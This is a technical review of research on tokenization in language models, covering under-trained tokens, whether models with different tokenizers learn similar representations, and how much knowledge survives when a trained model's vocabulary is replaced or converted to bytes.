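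distance = 1 − cos(e, u)

A small distance suggests that a token is under-trained. The researchers took the 2 percent of the vocabulary most likely to be under-trained by this measure and tested each token with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token a very likely output. If the token's probability stayed below 1 percent, they counted it as under-trained. This test typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 percent of a model's vocabulary as under-trained.

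Models with the same or nearly the same tokenizer can have different under-trained tokens if they learned from different text. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built its tokenizer from the same text they trained it on, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo 7B, which uses nearly the same tokenizer but learned from other text, had 178. _SolidGoldMagikarp was under-trained in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but was not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2.

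BPE also creates such tokens because it keeps the intermediate results of its merges. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both _TheNitromeFan and _TheNitrome, and the shorter token rarely occurs by itself. *MUTANT* (2025) reports far fewer suspect tokens in a small Llama model when the last tenth of the vocabulary held multi-word expressions instead of more word fragments.

For an under-trained token, a non-canonical split can give the model a better representation of the string than the canonical one. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses such splits as a repair. In its example, a model that received "fortawesome" as one token described it as a fort-building game. Given smaller tokens that spell the same string, the model correctly described it as an icon library.

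Tang and colleagues searched for the best replacement for each faulty token and tested the results on ten models, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The replacements fixed 85.1 percent of the faulty tokens on average. Their definition of a fault is much wider than Land and Bartolo's, since it includes tokens that a model can repeat but whose letters it can't spell out or count. But the method also fixed 82.2 percent of the tokens that the models couldn't repeat. In five of the models, accuracy on questions about things whose names contained faulty tokens rose from 43.7 to 69.3 percent.

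The choice of split made a large difference. In three models, undoing only the tokenizer's last merge fixed 38 to 44 percent of the tokens, and splitting every token into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54 percent. Choosing the split separately for each token fixed 85 to 89 percent. The search for these splits used only replacement tokens that the model could already repeat, spell and count correctly, so this workaround still depends on how well the model has learned other tokens.

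## Do models with different tokenizers learn the same representations?

Zellig Harris, in the 1950s, and J. R. Firth argued that people can learn much of a word's meaning from the words around it, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. If language models learn this way, two models with different tokenizers should learn different things. A model that receives "dogs" as dog and s can reuse what it has learned about dog, while a model with a single token for "dogs" has to learn from the text around that token.

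Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, apply the distributional hypothesis to tokens. A model trained only on text must learn everything from how tokens are distributed. They argue that this works only if tokens roughly correspond to the units people use, such as letters, word parts, words and phrases. If each token were as long as a book, a model could learn almost nothing, because hardly any token would occur twice. With smaller mismatches, the patterns are still in the text but are harder for the model to learn. They predict that models do best with plenty of whole-word tokens. They did not train models to test this, and they describe their broader claims as conjectures.

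The opposing argument is that the text and the world it describes are the same whichever tokenizer is used. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which a tokenizer doesn't prevent a model from approaching the true distribution of text as its training data grows. Two models whose tokenizers meet these conditions could in principle give every sentence the same probability but compute it from different internal representations. Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, large models are converging on the same representations, even across text and images, because they learn from so much data.

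Both arguments could be partly right. For example, tokenizers might affect how deep in the network a representation forms, but not what it ends up containing.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Existing models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 differ in training text and design as well as in their tokenizers, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect on their representations. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of the same design, each with about a billion parameters and the tokenizer of a different well-known model. The vocabularies range from 259 tokens, mostly single bytes, to more than 256,000. The training text was in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. A token that occurred in several vocabularies began with the same random embedding in each of those models.

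The models trained on different amounts of text because each was given about 100 billion tokens, which is roughly 100 gigabytes for the byte tokenizer but 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. Equal amounts of text would have required different numbers of training steps. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on matched amounts of text, and found that the amount affected accuracy on ordinary questions but didn't explain the differences in robustness reported below.

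Their main test uses 40 simple questions, such as the capital of France, in all five languages, with smaller sets on arithmetic and science. Native speakers altered the questions in ways that change the tokens but mostly preserve the meaning. They added typos, left out accents, imitated text typed on a foreign keyboard, wrote Chinese in Latin letters and used decorative Unicode characters. The score is the relative loss of accuracy:

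drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after the change) / original accuracy

| Tokenizer | Average drop | English spelling and grammar errors | Noise in other languages | Unicode styling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TokenMonster | 17% | 8% | 18% | 51% |
| XGLM | 22% | 10% | 22% | 11% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 22% | 4% | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-2 | 25% | 7% | 21% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 | 26% | 11% | 24% | 59% |
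| Tekken | 27% | 18% | 21% | 54% |

Some of these differences have an obvious cause. XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative characters to plain ones before it splits the text, so the model never receives the decoration. A typo changes only a byte or two of ByT5's input, but it can completely change how a tokenizer with larger tokens splits the text. For example, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits a misspaced version of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") into gü, ns, ay and ısı.

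TokenMonster did best on average, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps, because it limits how many ways the same word can be split. For example, it uses the same token for "hello" with or without a space in front. But the TokenMonster model was also less accurate on the original questions, and accuracy that starts closer to chance on a multiple-choice test has less room to fall.

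Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size, but their figures suggest the two effects are more comparable. The average drops for the 13 tokenizers other than TokenMonster range from 22 to 27 percent. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, increasing model size from 1 to 7 billion parameters reduced the drop from 26 to 22 percent.

Most of the models perform similarly on unaltered English. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) lists their scores on ANALOGICAL, a benchmark where guessing would score 25 percent. Twelve of the 14 models scored between 75 and 82 percent. The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer scored 70 percent, and the one with BERT's tokenizer scored 36 percent.

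Similar scores don't imply similar representations, and prediction error is no better as a guide. Researchers usually compare models with different tokenizers by the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text:

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token)

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte favors some tokenizers even when the models have learned nothing. If an untrained model gives all tokens the same probability, a larger vocabulary raises the bits per token but lowers the number of tokens. On English web text, the product of the two, and so bits per byte, is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Among models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, bits per byte also had little relation to test scores, with correlations between +0.02 and −0.30 on four benchmarks. To find out whether models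 have learned the same representations, researchers have to examine their embeddings and hidden states.

### The last digit of a number

Numbers make a good test case because their structure is known exactly. Llama 3's tokenizer has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. The token for 347 doesn't show the model that the number ends in 7 or comes after 346, just as a word's token doesn't show its letters.

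Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. Dividing 347 by 2, 5 and 10 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 7, which mathematicians write as 347 mod 2, mod 5 and mod 10. The remainder after division by 10 is simply the last digit, and it determines the other two. If a probe can read it for numbers that were not in its training data, the model must have given numbers with the same last digit something in common, even when they differ greatly in size. Fu and colleagues corrected the probes' accuracy for guessing. For a divisor T,

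κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

so 0 means chance and 1 means that every answer was correct.

Earlier studies had looked for a weaker sign, a periodic pattern in which part of the embedding repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers as one counts up. Fu and colleagues found such patterns in every system they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The patterns also appeared in older word vectors and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text.

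A periodic pattern doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder. Fu and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial embedding that consists of one value:

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit)

With A = 1 and B = 0.001, the numbers 7, 17 and 347 get the values 7, 7.001 and 7.034, so numbers that end in 7 form a tight group. With B = 100, they get 7, 107 and 3,407, and numbers with other endings lie between them. The repeating part is the same in both cases, but a linear probe can separate the last digits only in the first. Real models also differ in this way. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger pattern of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet probes of the LSTM's embeddings did no better than chance, while probes of the transformer's reached a κ of 0.96 for division by 2 and 0.85 for division by 10.

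In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was at least 0.98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of the numbers below 1,000, the non-transformer model Mamba has 877, and DeepSeek-V3 has all 1,000. This is good evidence that models with different tokenizers converge, but it covers a limited range of tokenizers, because the test excludes models that split every number into single digits. For other remainders, κ varied even among models with the same tokenizer. For division by 3, it rose from 0.34 in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 at 3 billion and almost 1 at 8 billion.

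The distributional hypothesis explains much of this code. When Fu and colleagues swapped numbers between documents, so that they no longer fitted the surrounding text, κ for the last digit fell from 0.85 to 0.29. When they replaced each number with a random one, sampled by how often each number occurs, κ fell to chance level. The periodic patterns remained in both cases.

#### When the tokenizer decides

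Fu and colleagues also trained models on addition alone, without any ordinary text, and there the tokenizer decided whether the code appeared. Suppose a model adds 347,912 and 231,405 in three-digit tokens:

- 912 + 405 = 1,317, so the last token is 317, and 1 carries over.
- 347 + 231 + 1 = 579, so the first token is 579.

The model has to compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000. This favors embeddings that group numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1,000. With one token per six-digit number, the answer is the single token 579317, and the model doesn't need to compute remainders.

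In a comparison on six-digit addition, the model with three-digit tokens developed both the periodic patterns and readable remainders, while the model with six-digit tokens developed neither. The second model's task is also harder in other ways, because a vocabulary of six-digit numbers needs up to a million tokens, and each one occurs far less often in training.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the code also failed to appear when Fu and colleagues used only sums up to 999, with one token per number and about a thousand passes through the data. In one of these runs, the model suddenly learned to add pairs it had not been trained on, but its remainders stayed unreadable, so a model can learn addition without this code. The written form of the numbers also matters, since models trained on addition in base 15 developed readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

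### What the model has to write

A tokenizer determines the form of both a model's input and its output. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) varied the two separately. They trained four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers, with either single digits or whole numbers as tokens on each side of the equals sign. They reversed the digits, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. This lets the model start with the units and carry forward, as people do on paper.

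They then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model starts its answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five best checkpoints of each kind.

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Correct sums | Digits of the result that probes could read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% | Units |
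| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | Units, tens and hundreds |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three, but the units less clearly |

When numbers on both sides are tokenized into single digits, probes of the last layer predict the tens digit with 11 percent accuracy and the hundreds digit with 10 percent, about the same as guessing.

This happens because the model gets feedback on exactly one token at each position during training. If that token is the units digit, working out the tens digit doesn't help yet, and the model can do it at the next step. If the token is the whole number 578, an error in any digit makes the answer wrong, so the model has to determine all three digits at once. Changing the output tokens altered this pattern but changing the input tokens did not, so Baeumel and colleagues attribute much of the effect of tokenization to the output.

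On this view, two models that learn from the same text with different tokenizers are solving different problems. A model with a single token for "unbelievable" has to produce the whole word in one step, while a model that splits the word can produce "un" first and the rest in later steps. Baeumel and colleagues expect their result to extend to words, dates and computer code, but they tested it only on addition.

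The input has some effect, even in their own results. They report that accuracy during training depended on the output tokens, but among the best checkpoints, only the model with whole numbers as both input and output was clearly worse. The input made a larger difference when they repeated the experiment with digits in the normal order. The hundreds then come first and may depend on a carry from the tens, so the model has to work out the carry before it outputs the hundreds. With single-digit output, probes at the equals sign then read the tens with 29 percent accuracy if the input was also in single digits, but 69 percent if it was in whole numbers.

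The weak result for the units in the last row of the table also fits the findings of Fu and colleagues, who could not read last digits from the embeddings of models that added whole-number tokens. Such a model can produce the right token without storing its last digit in a form a linear probe can use.

### Comparing hidden states directly

Two models are easiest to compare when they share a tokenizer, because every token in one has a counterpart in the other. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from models in the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of token embeddings in each model, and checked whether the similarities matched across models. The similarities mostly matched within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, even though the embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, but the match was weak within Gemma 2.

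The similarity extends to hidden states. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between two models' output embeddings, the vectors used in the unembedding step. They used it to transfer steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behavior, such as making it refuse more requests. Vectors from small Llama 3 models usually had a similar effect in the 8-billion-parameter version.

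The larger Llama 3 models have separate tables for input and output embeddings, and only the output tables matched well across models. This may be because the tokens a model has to predict influence its representations more than the tokens it reads, but Lee and colleagues leave the question open. Their results also don't show that the shared tokenizer causes the match, since models in a family probably share much of their training text too.

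The same method works poorly across tokenizers because it needs tokens that all the models share. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), a comparison of 19 models, started with 3,471 shared strings. Adding one model with a 30,000-token vocabulary for a non-Latin script reduced that number to 152.

Other methods compare models without matching their vocabularies. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares the hidden states of 14 models at the last token of each problem. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) aligns the tokens of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and learns a joint set of features from their middle layers. But models from different developers differ in so many ways that neither comparison can isolate the effect of the tokenizer.

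#### Two languages in one model

The most direct evidence on hidden states comes from *Alignment without Transfer* by von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026). They trained 39 models with a billion parameters and 16 layers each, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They gave every tokenizer 64,000 tokens but built the tokenizers from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. A vocabulary shared among 419 languages has little room for German, so the tokenizer splits German words into more pieces.

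For each bilingual model, the study measured how often a sentence and its translation were each other's closest match at every layer. This shows how the tokenizer affects the formation of a representation shared by both languages. It can't show whether two models represent a sentence in the same way, because it compares two languages inside one model.

The tokenizer mattered mainly in layers 0 to 8, where a vocabulary with more room for the second language generally made translations more alike. In layers 9 to 15, the match was already high with either the 419-language or the five-language tokenizer. At least 90 percent of English and German sentences first matched in layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, layer 12 with 20 languages, layer 11 with five and layer 10 with two. This is probably because the model needs extra layers to assemble finely split words, as in the patching experiments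 of Busigin and Pinter. Using the logit lens, von Rad and colleagues also found correct answers to factual questions in earlier layers with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one.

Tokenizers with fewer languages also fit more text into the same number of tokens, so the models that used them were better overall. About three quarters of the effect on matching sentences remained after von Rad and colleagues adjusted for model quality. One adjustment used bits per byte, which isn't neutral between tokenizers, but adjusting for factual accuracy gave a similar result.

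Even when models are trained on the same text, the choice of tokenizer can also affect where they store facts, and how far two languages rely on the same neurons. Von Rad and colleagues found the 100 MLP neurons that contributed most to a fact in one language, switched them off, and measured the damage to the same fact in a second language. They subtracted the damage from switching off neurons for unrelated facts, then divided the result by the corresponding figure for the second language's own neurons. A ratio of 1 would mean that the first language's neurons mattered as much as the second language's own. For French, the ratio was 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer and 0.56 with the two-language one. For Arabic, it was 0.10 and 0.33, while for Chinese it hardly changed.

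Yet the models didn't learn more from the second language as a result. Von Rad and colleagues measured how much adding English to the training text reduced a model's prediction error in the other language, compared with a model trained on that language alone. Both models in each comparison used the same tokenizer, so the bias in bits per byte largely cancels out. English helped French, made little difference to German and slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese, and this order was the same with all four tokenizers. Averaged over the language pairs, each tokenizer's result was within half a percentage point of the overall mean. The researchers trained each configuration only once, on at most 30 billion tokens, so they could have missed a small effect.

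## Can a trained model change its tokenizer and keep what it knows?

Models trained with different tokenizers may end up with similar representations, but that doesn't show whether any one model's knowledge depends on its tokens. A more direct test is to give a trained model a new vocabulary and measure how much of its knowledge remains. Knowledge stored in the layers should survive once they receive suitable input, while knowledge stored in the embeddings of particular tokens should be lost when those embeddings are replaced.

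The best conversions have preserved most of a model's general knowledge, even when they replaced all its tokens with single bytes. Arithmetic and facts about written characters have been more easily lost. The evidence that knowledge was kept is strongest when the model needed little retraining, because retraining can also reteach what was lost.

### Adding words to the vocabulary

The smallest change is to add new tokens while keeping the old vocabulary. When a word is split into several tokens, a model can combine them into a hidden state that represents the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues used this hidden state as the embedding of a new token, so the model could read the word as one token without retraining. Mehta and colleagues extended the idea to languages whose words are split into many tokens, where one new token can replace many old ones. Adding tokens is only a weak test of whether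 a model's knowledge can be separated from its tokenizer, because the model built the new embedding from its old tokens and still has all of them.

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, made a much larger addition. They gave Gemma 3 12B more than 80,000 new tokens to improve its coverage of Ukrainian, which reduced the number of tokens in Ukrainian text by about a third. They froze all the layers and the old embeddings, and trained only the embeddings of the new tokens:

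1. Each new token starts with a weighted average of the embeddings of similar tokens in the old vocabulary.
2. Two copies of the model process the same text, one with the old tokenizer and one with the new. The method divides the text into the shortest segments that start and end at a token boundary in both versions. A segment is often a word, which might be three tokens in the old version and one in the new.
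3. In a chosen layer, the method takes the weighted value vectors that attention adds up at the last token of each segment, and groups them by the segment they come from.
4. Training adjusts the new embeddings until each segment contributes about the same in both copies.

For the last token i of one segment and an earlier or identical segment k, the contribution is

s(i, k) = Σ A(i, j) v(j)

The sum covers all tokens j in segment k, where A(i, j) is the attention weight and v(j) is the value vector. The training loss is the average squared difference between the old and new versions of s. The method compares only the sums, so the number of tokens in a segment doesn't matter.

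Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl matched the two copies at layer 12 of 34. In their tests, results improved at first as they matched at deeper layers, then leveled off between a quarter and a third of the way through the model. They connect this with the depth at which models finish assembling words.

| Gemma 3 12B in Ukrainian | Understanding | Generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old tokenizer | 78.18 | 12.68 |
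| New tokens, starting embeddings only | 42.96 | 2.07 |
| New embeddings trained to predict the next token | 73.78 | 8.72 |
| New embeddings trained to match attention | 77.27 | 11.81 |

The understanding score is the average accuracy on two multiple-choice tests. The generation score measures how closely the model's translations and summaries match reference texts. Both kinds of training took seven hours.

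The layers did not change, so the training can't have rebuilt any knowledge in them. This is good evidence that the knowledge of Ukrainian already in the layers can be used with tokens they never received in their original training. However, the average score for generation doesn't show a drop on one test. The score for translating from English into Ukrainian fell from 14.36 to 8.70 on that test, while the score for the opposite direction rose slightly. On another test of translation into Ukrainian, the score rose from 3.52 to 4.71. The model apparently handles the new tokens well as input but less reliably as output.

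Smaller models lost more. Averaged over Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili, the understanding score fell from 58.3 to 55.2 for Gemma 3 4B and from 61.1 to 54.0 for Qwen 3 4B. Their generation scores fell by about 43 and 33 percent, respectively.

### Replacing one vocabulary with another

A full replacement also removes every old token that the new vocabulary lacks. In *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Fernandes Neto, 2025), the researchers gave Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, the vocabulary of Llama 3 without training anything. The two vocabularies share about 71,000 tokens, slightly more than half, and these kept their Mistral embeddings. For every other token t, the method finds a weighted sum of shared tokens that approximates its embedding in Llama, then applies the same weights to Mistral's embeddings:

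Llama embedding of t ≈ Σ α_j × (Llama embedding of shared token j)

new Mistral embedding of t = Σ α_j × (Mistral embedding of shared token j)

Orthogonal matching pursuit selects the shared tokens one at a time, each time picking the token that best matches what the current sum leaves unexplained and then recalculating all the weights. Goddard and Fernandes Neto recommend 64 tokens per sum. In an example with eight, the Portuguese word "várias" ("several") becomes a mixture that includes "varias", "diversas", "various" and the fragment "ários", minus a little of "Brief". Reusing the weights makes sense only if the two models' embeddings have roughly the same geometry, which the researchers assume but don't prove.

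On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral NeMo's score fell only from 64.5 to 62.2 percent. But it was still 58.5 percent when every new token's embedding was all zeros, which contain no information. Much of the 62.2 percent therefore reflects the shared tokens, which had not changed. In a second experiment, a small Llama model received the vocabulary of Qwen 2.5, which included nearly all the English tokens that mattered for the test. The method then did no better than zeros.

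Replacing Mistral NeMo's tokenizer with Llama 3's badly damaged its arithmetic. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 55.9 to 14.6 percent. The model had learned numbers one digit at a time, but now it received a number such as 347 as one token with an approximate embedding. The model often gave single-digit answers to problems that needed several digits.

To check this explanation, Goddard and Fernandes Neto put Mistral NeMo's tokenizer into Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models' tokenizers use one token per digit, and accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 82.6 to 78.0 percent. Setting the new tokens' embeddings to zero gave 77.8 percent, so the unchanged digit tokens probably preserved the arithmetic, not the quality of the approximations. A model's ability to calculate evidently depends on how its tokenizer splits numbers, at least until the model has some retraining.

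In *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced Llama 3.2 3B's tokenizer with Qwen2's and trained the new version using the original model as a teacher. The two versions predict different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared directly. The researchers instead converted the teacher's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. If the teacher gives "the" a probability of 0.3 and "to" 0.2, and no other likely token starts with t, then the probability of t is 0.5. They trained the new version to match these probabilities through an extra output layer, which they removed afterward.

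Accuracy on MMLU fell from 60.5 to 58.3 percent. Ordinary training without a teacher reached 57.1 percent, so the teacher contributed little. The model became much worse at following precise instructions, and its score on the IFEval test fell from 66.3 to 30.6 percent. Another method in the same comparison scored 62.8 percent on IFEval, so the new tokenizer alone doesn't explain this loss.

### Moving to bytes with the old units inside

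When Singh and colleagues converted the same Llama model to bytes, its MMLU score fell to 39.1 percent (guessing gives 25 percent). The four other methods they tried scored between 37.6 and 39.8 percent. In every experiment, the only changes they allowed in the layers were small adjustments to the attention weights. That may be too little for a model that now has to build every word from single bytes.

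*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converts Olmo 3 7B, an open model, to work with bytes, and avoids the problem by grouping them into larger units. A small network reads the bytes, predicts where the old tokenizer would have cut the text, and passes one vector per piece to the original transformer. Another small network turns the transformer's output back into bytes.

The researchers first froze the transformer and trained the small networks to imitate the old tokenizer's embeddings and the model's predictions. In a trial with the smaller OLMo 2 1B, the average score on nine tests fell from 59.3 to 55.6, or to 57.9 when the model used the tokenizer's exact boundaries. The model no longer needed a tokenizer to prepare its input, but the vectors that reached the transformer were almost identical to the old token embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998.

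Minixhofer and colleagues then trained the whole model on about 39 billion tokens' worth of text. To separate the effect of using bytes from the effect of this training, they also trained the ordinary Olmo 3 on the same text.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 after further training | Bolmo 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
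| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Jeopardy quiz, written answers | 60.3 | 63.1 | 56.8 |
| CUTE (editing letters and words) | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |

Most of Bolmo's loss in mathematics also occurred in the model that kept its tokens, so the change to bytes can't be the main cause. But on the quiz, further training improved the token model while Bolmo got worse. The gap between the two models shrank from 6.3 points to 1.5 when the same kind of question came with answer options, so Bolmo may have kept many of these facts but become worse at producing them. Nearly three quarters of Bolmo's gain on CUTE also appeared in the token model, because the training text included spelling exercises.

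A further experiment tested whether Bolmo's layers still worked like those of Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 that had learned to follow instructions, subtracted the weights of the base model and added the difference to Bolmo's transformer layers:

new Bolmo = Bolmo + (tuned Olmo 3 − base Olmo 3)

Without any further training, Bolmo's score on IFEval rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for the tuned Olmo 3. This gain would be unlikely if the retraining had reorganized the layers, so it is good evidence that they kept most of their original structure. However, Bolmo's pieces of text still largely matched the old tokens.

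Bolmo can also use longer pieces, which makes it faster, but its performance declines gradually as the pieces get longer. Of three ways to join the old pieces, merging common pairs, as BPE does, worked best. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that this method created the fewest new combinations and so stayed closest to the original model's units.

### Qwen3.8 without its tokens

Zhang and colleagues did not group bytes at all when they converted Qwen3.8 27B in November 2026, so each byte passes through all 64 layers by itself. They cut the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, of which 256 are the possible bytes and the rest are special markers and unused entries. This removed about 2.5 billion of the model's 26.9 billion language parameters, including the embedding of every token longer than one byte.

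The bytes already had embeddings, because the original tokenizer built its longer tokens from them. But the model had little training on words split into single bytes, especially in Chinese, where a character usually takes three bytes. The original tokenizer encodes 99.4 percent of Chinese characters in units larger than a byte.

Zhang and colleagues retrained all the language layers in two stages. The first used dialogues and exercises that the original Qwen model had written based on dictionaries of Chinese characters and words. The second added Wikipedia articles, which made up 54 percent of the 4.77 gigabytes of text the model learned to predict over both stages. The retraining took 178.6 hours on eight H200 processors.

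#### English recovered before Chinese

Right after the cut, the model was very bad at predicting text, as its bits per byte show (lower is better):

| Point in training | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model with tokens | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Bytes, before retraining | 4.43 | 3.02 |
| After 100 steps | 0.58 | 2.02 |
| End of the first stage | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| End of the second stage | 0.55 | 0.74 |

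The final scores don't show that the byte version became better at language, because the test text came from the same sources as its training text. But the model recovered so quickly that its layers must already have contained most of what they needed, and mainly had to learn how to read and write it in bytes. A hundred steps cover roughly 55 megabytes of text, far too little to teach a model English from nothing.

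Chinese took much longer, and a small test with 12 technical terms, such as "gradient descent" and "hash table", suggests why. After the first stage, Zhang and colleagues asked about each term in five ways:

| Question | Correct after the first stage |
| --- | --- |
| Give the Chinese term for an English one | 0 of 12 |
| Give the English term for a Chinese one | 6 of 12 |
| Asked and answered in Chinese | 6 of 12 |
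| Asked in English, with an answer in Chinese required | 11 of 12 |
| Asked in Chinese, with the English term in parentheses | 12 of 12 |

The model evidently still knew these concepts and could write about them in Chinese. Adding the English term to a Chinese question raised the score from 6 to 12. It lacked the link between a Chinese term and its concept, in both directions. After 3,000 steps of the second stage, the model gave all 12 Chinese terms and 10 of the 12 English ones. With only 12 terms, the exact scores mean little, but the difference between 0 and 11 is too large to be chance.

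#### What the finished byte model kept

The next table compares the original and byte versions on the same tests. Most of the character tests with thinking used only 100 questions each.

| Test | Original → bytes, without thinking | Original → bytes, with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 79.4 → 78.1 | 80.1 → 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.8 → 93.6 | 94.0 → 95.4 |
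| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4 → 96.0 | 97.0 → 93.0 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 92.7 → 90.2 | 90.2 → 88.4 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.1 → 83.4 | 89.9 → 85.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 76.2 | 87.8 → 88.2 |
| CUTE | 75.2 → 84.0 | 89.4 → 91.2 |
| Pronunciation of a Chinese character | 98.0 → 91.5 | 99 → 88 |
| Choosing a Chinese homophone | 96.5 → 57.5 | 99 → 88 |
| Strokes in a Chinese character | 63.0 → 47.0 | 69 → 34 |

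The differences on MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and HumanEval+ are small enough to be explained by the choice of questions, but the loss on Chinese exams is too large for that. The model kept far more of its mathematical ability here than in the swap without training, even though the new vocabulary again changed most of the input. It may have helped that each digit was already a single byte.

The gains on CUTE came mostly from tasks that involve letters. When the model answered without thinking, its accuracy at replacing a letter rose from 37.2 to 71.2 percent, while its accuracy at replacing a word stayed at about 96 percent. But the byte version writes only about a quarter as much Chinese text per second, although each step takes about the same time.

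The homophone test asks which of four characters sounds like a given one. The byte version got 85 of 200 questions wrong, and in 71 of those it chose the first option. It could still give the pronunciation of most single characters, so it can't have lost all the knowledge it needed. It apparently had trouble retrieving and comparing several pronunciations before it answered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking does not recover this kind of knowledge, but for homophones it narrowed the gap from 39 points to 11.

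The loss for stroke counts looks more like missing knowledge, since the byte version did even worse with thinking. The original model usually received a common character as one token or as part of one, and could attach facts such as the stroke count to that token. The byte version has to assemble the character from three bytes before it can retrieve any facts about it. The dictionary exercises, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, covered pronunciations and meanings but not stroke counts, which may be why the counts recovered less well.

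### Did retraining reconnect the knowledge or rebuild it?

A model that answers correctly after retraining may have kept the fact or learned it again. Relearning is a serious possibility for Qwen3.8 because its retraining text included 2.56 gigabytes of Wikipedia and a lot of text written by the original model, both of which contain many facts that could help on a general knowledge test. The Chinese terms recovered from 0 to 12, which fits either explanation, since the second stage contained more of the dictionary exercises as well as the articles.

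However, a few gigabytes of new text can't have rebuilt most of the knowledge and skills that survived, because they came from training on tens of trillions of tokens. The Ukrainian experiment with Gemma is stronger evidence against rebuilding because it left the layers unchanged, but it also kept the old vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen3.8 only on Chinese and English, so its ability in other languages is another check on what it kept. They asked both versions to copy a sentence, translate one and name a capital city in each of 22 languages. With thinking turned off, the byte version copied correctly in all 22 and still wrote usable text in 11, including Russian, Arabic, Japanese and German. The retraining text didn't contain these languages, so the model can't have relearned them from it, and Russian and Arabic don't share a script with Chinese or English. The layers must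 have kept this ability and been able to use it through bytes.

In the other 11 languages, the byte version's writing broke down. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". The original model named the capital correctly in all 22 languages, and the byte version did so in 13. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of retraining text in these languages, not to the use of bytes. Some of the knowledge was evidently still there, because the output in Greek, Korean, Ukrainian and Indonesian became usable again when the model could think before answering. The output in Arabic, Vietnamese and Swahili got worse, however, and with three tasks per language, the test can detect only large effects.

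Further training in two languages can also make a model forget others, even if its tokenizer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did not train the original Qwen3.8 on the same text for comparison, although Minixhofer and colleagues did this with Olmo 3. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the damage came from switching to bytes and how much came from the retraining. To separate surviving facts from relearned ones, researchers would also have to keep some facts out of the retraining text and test the model on those.
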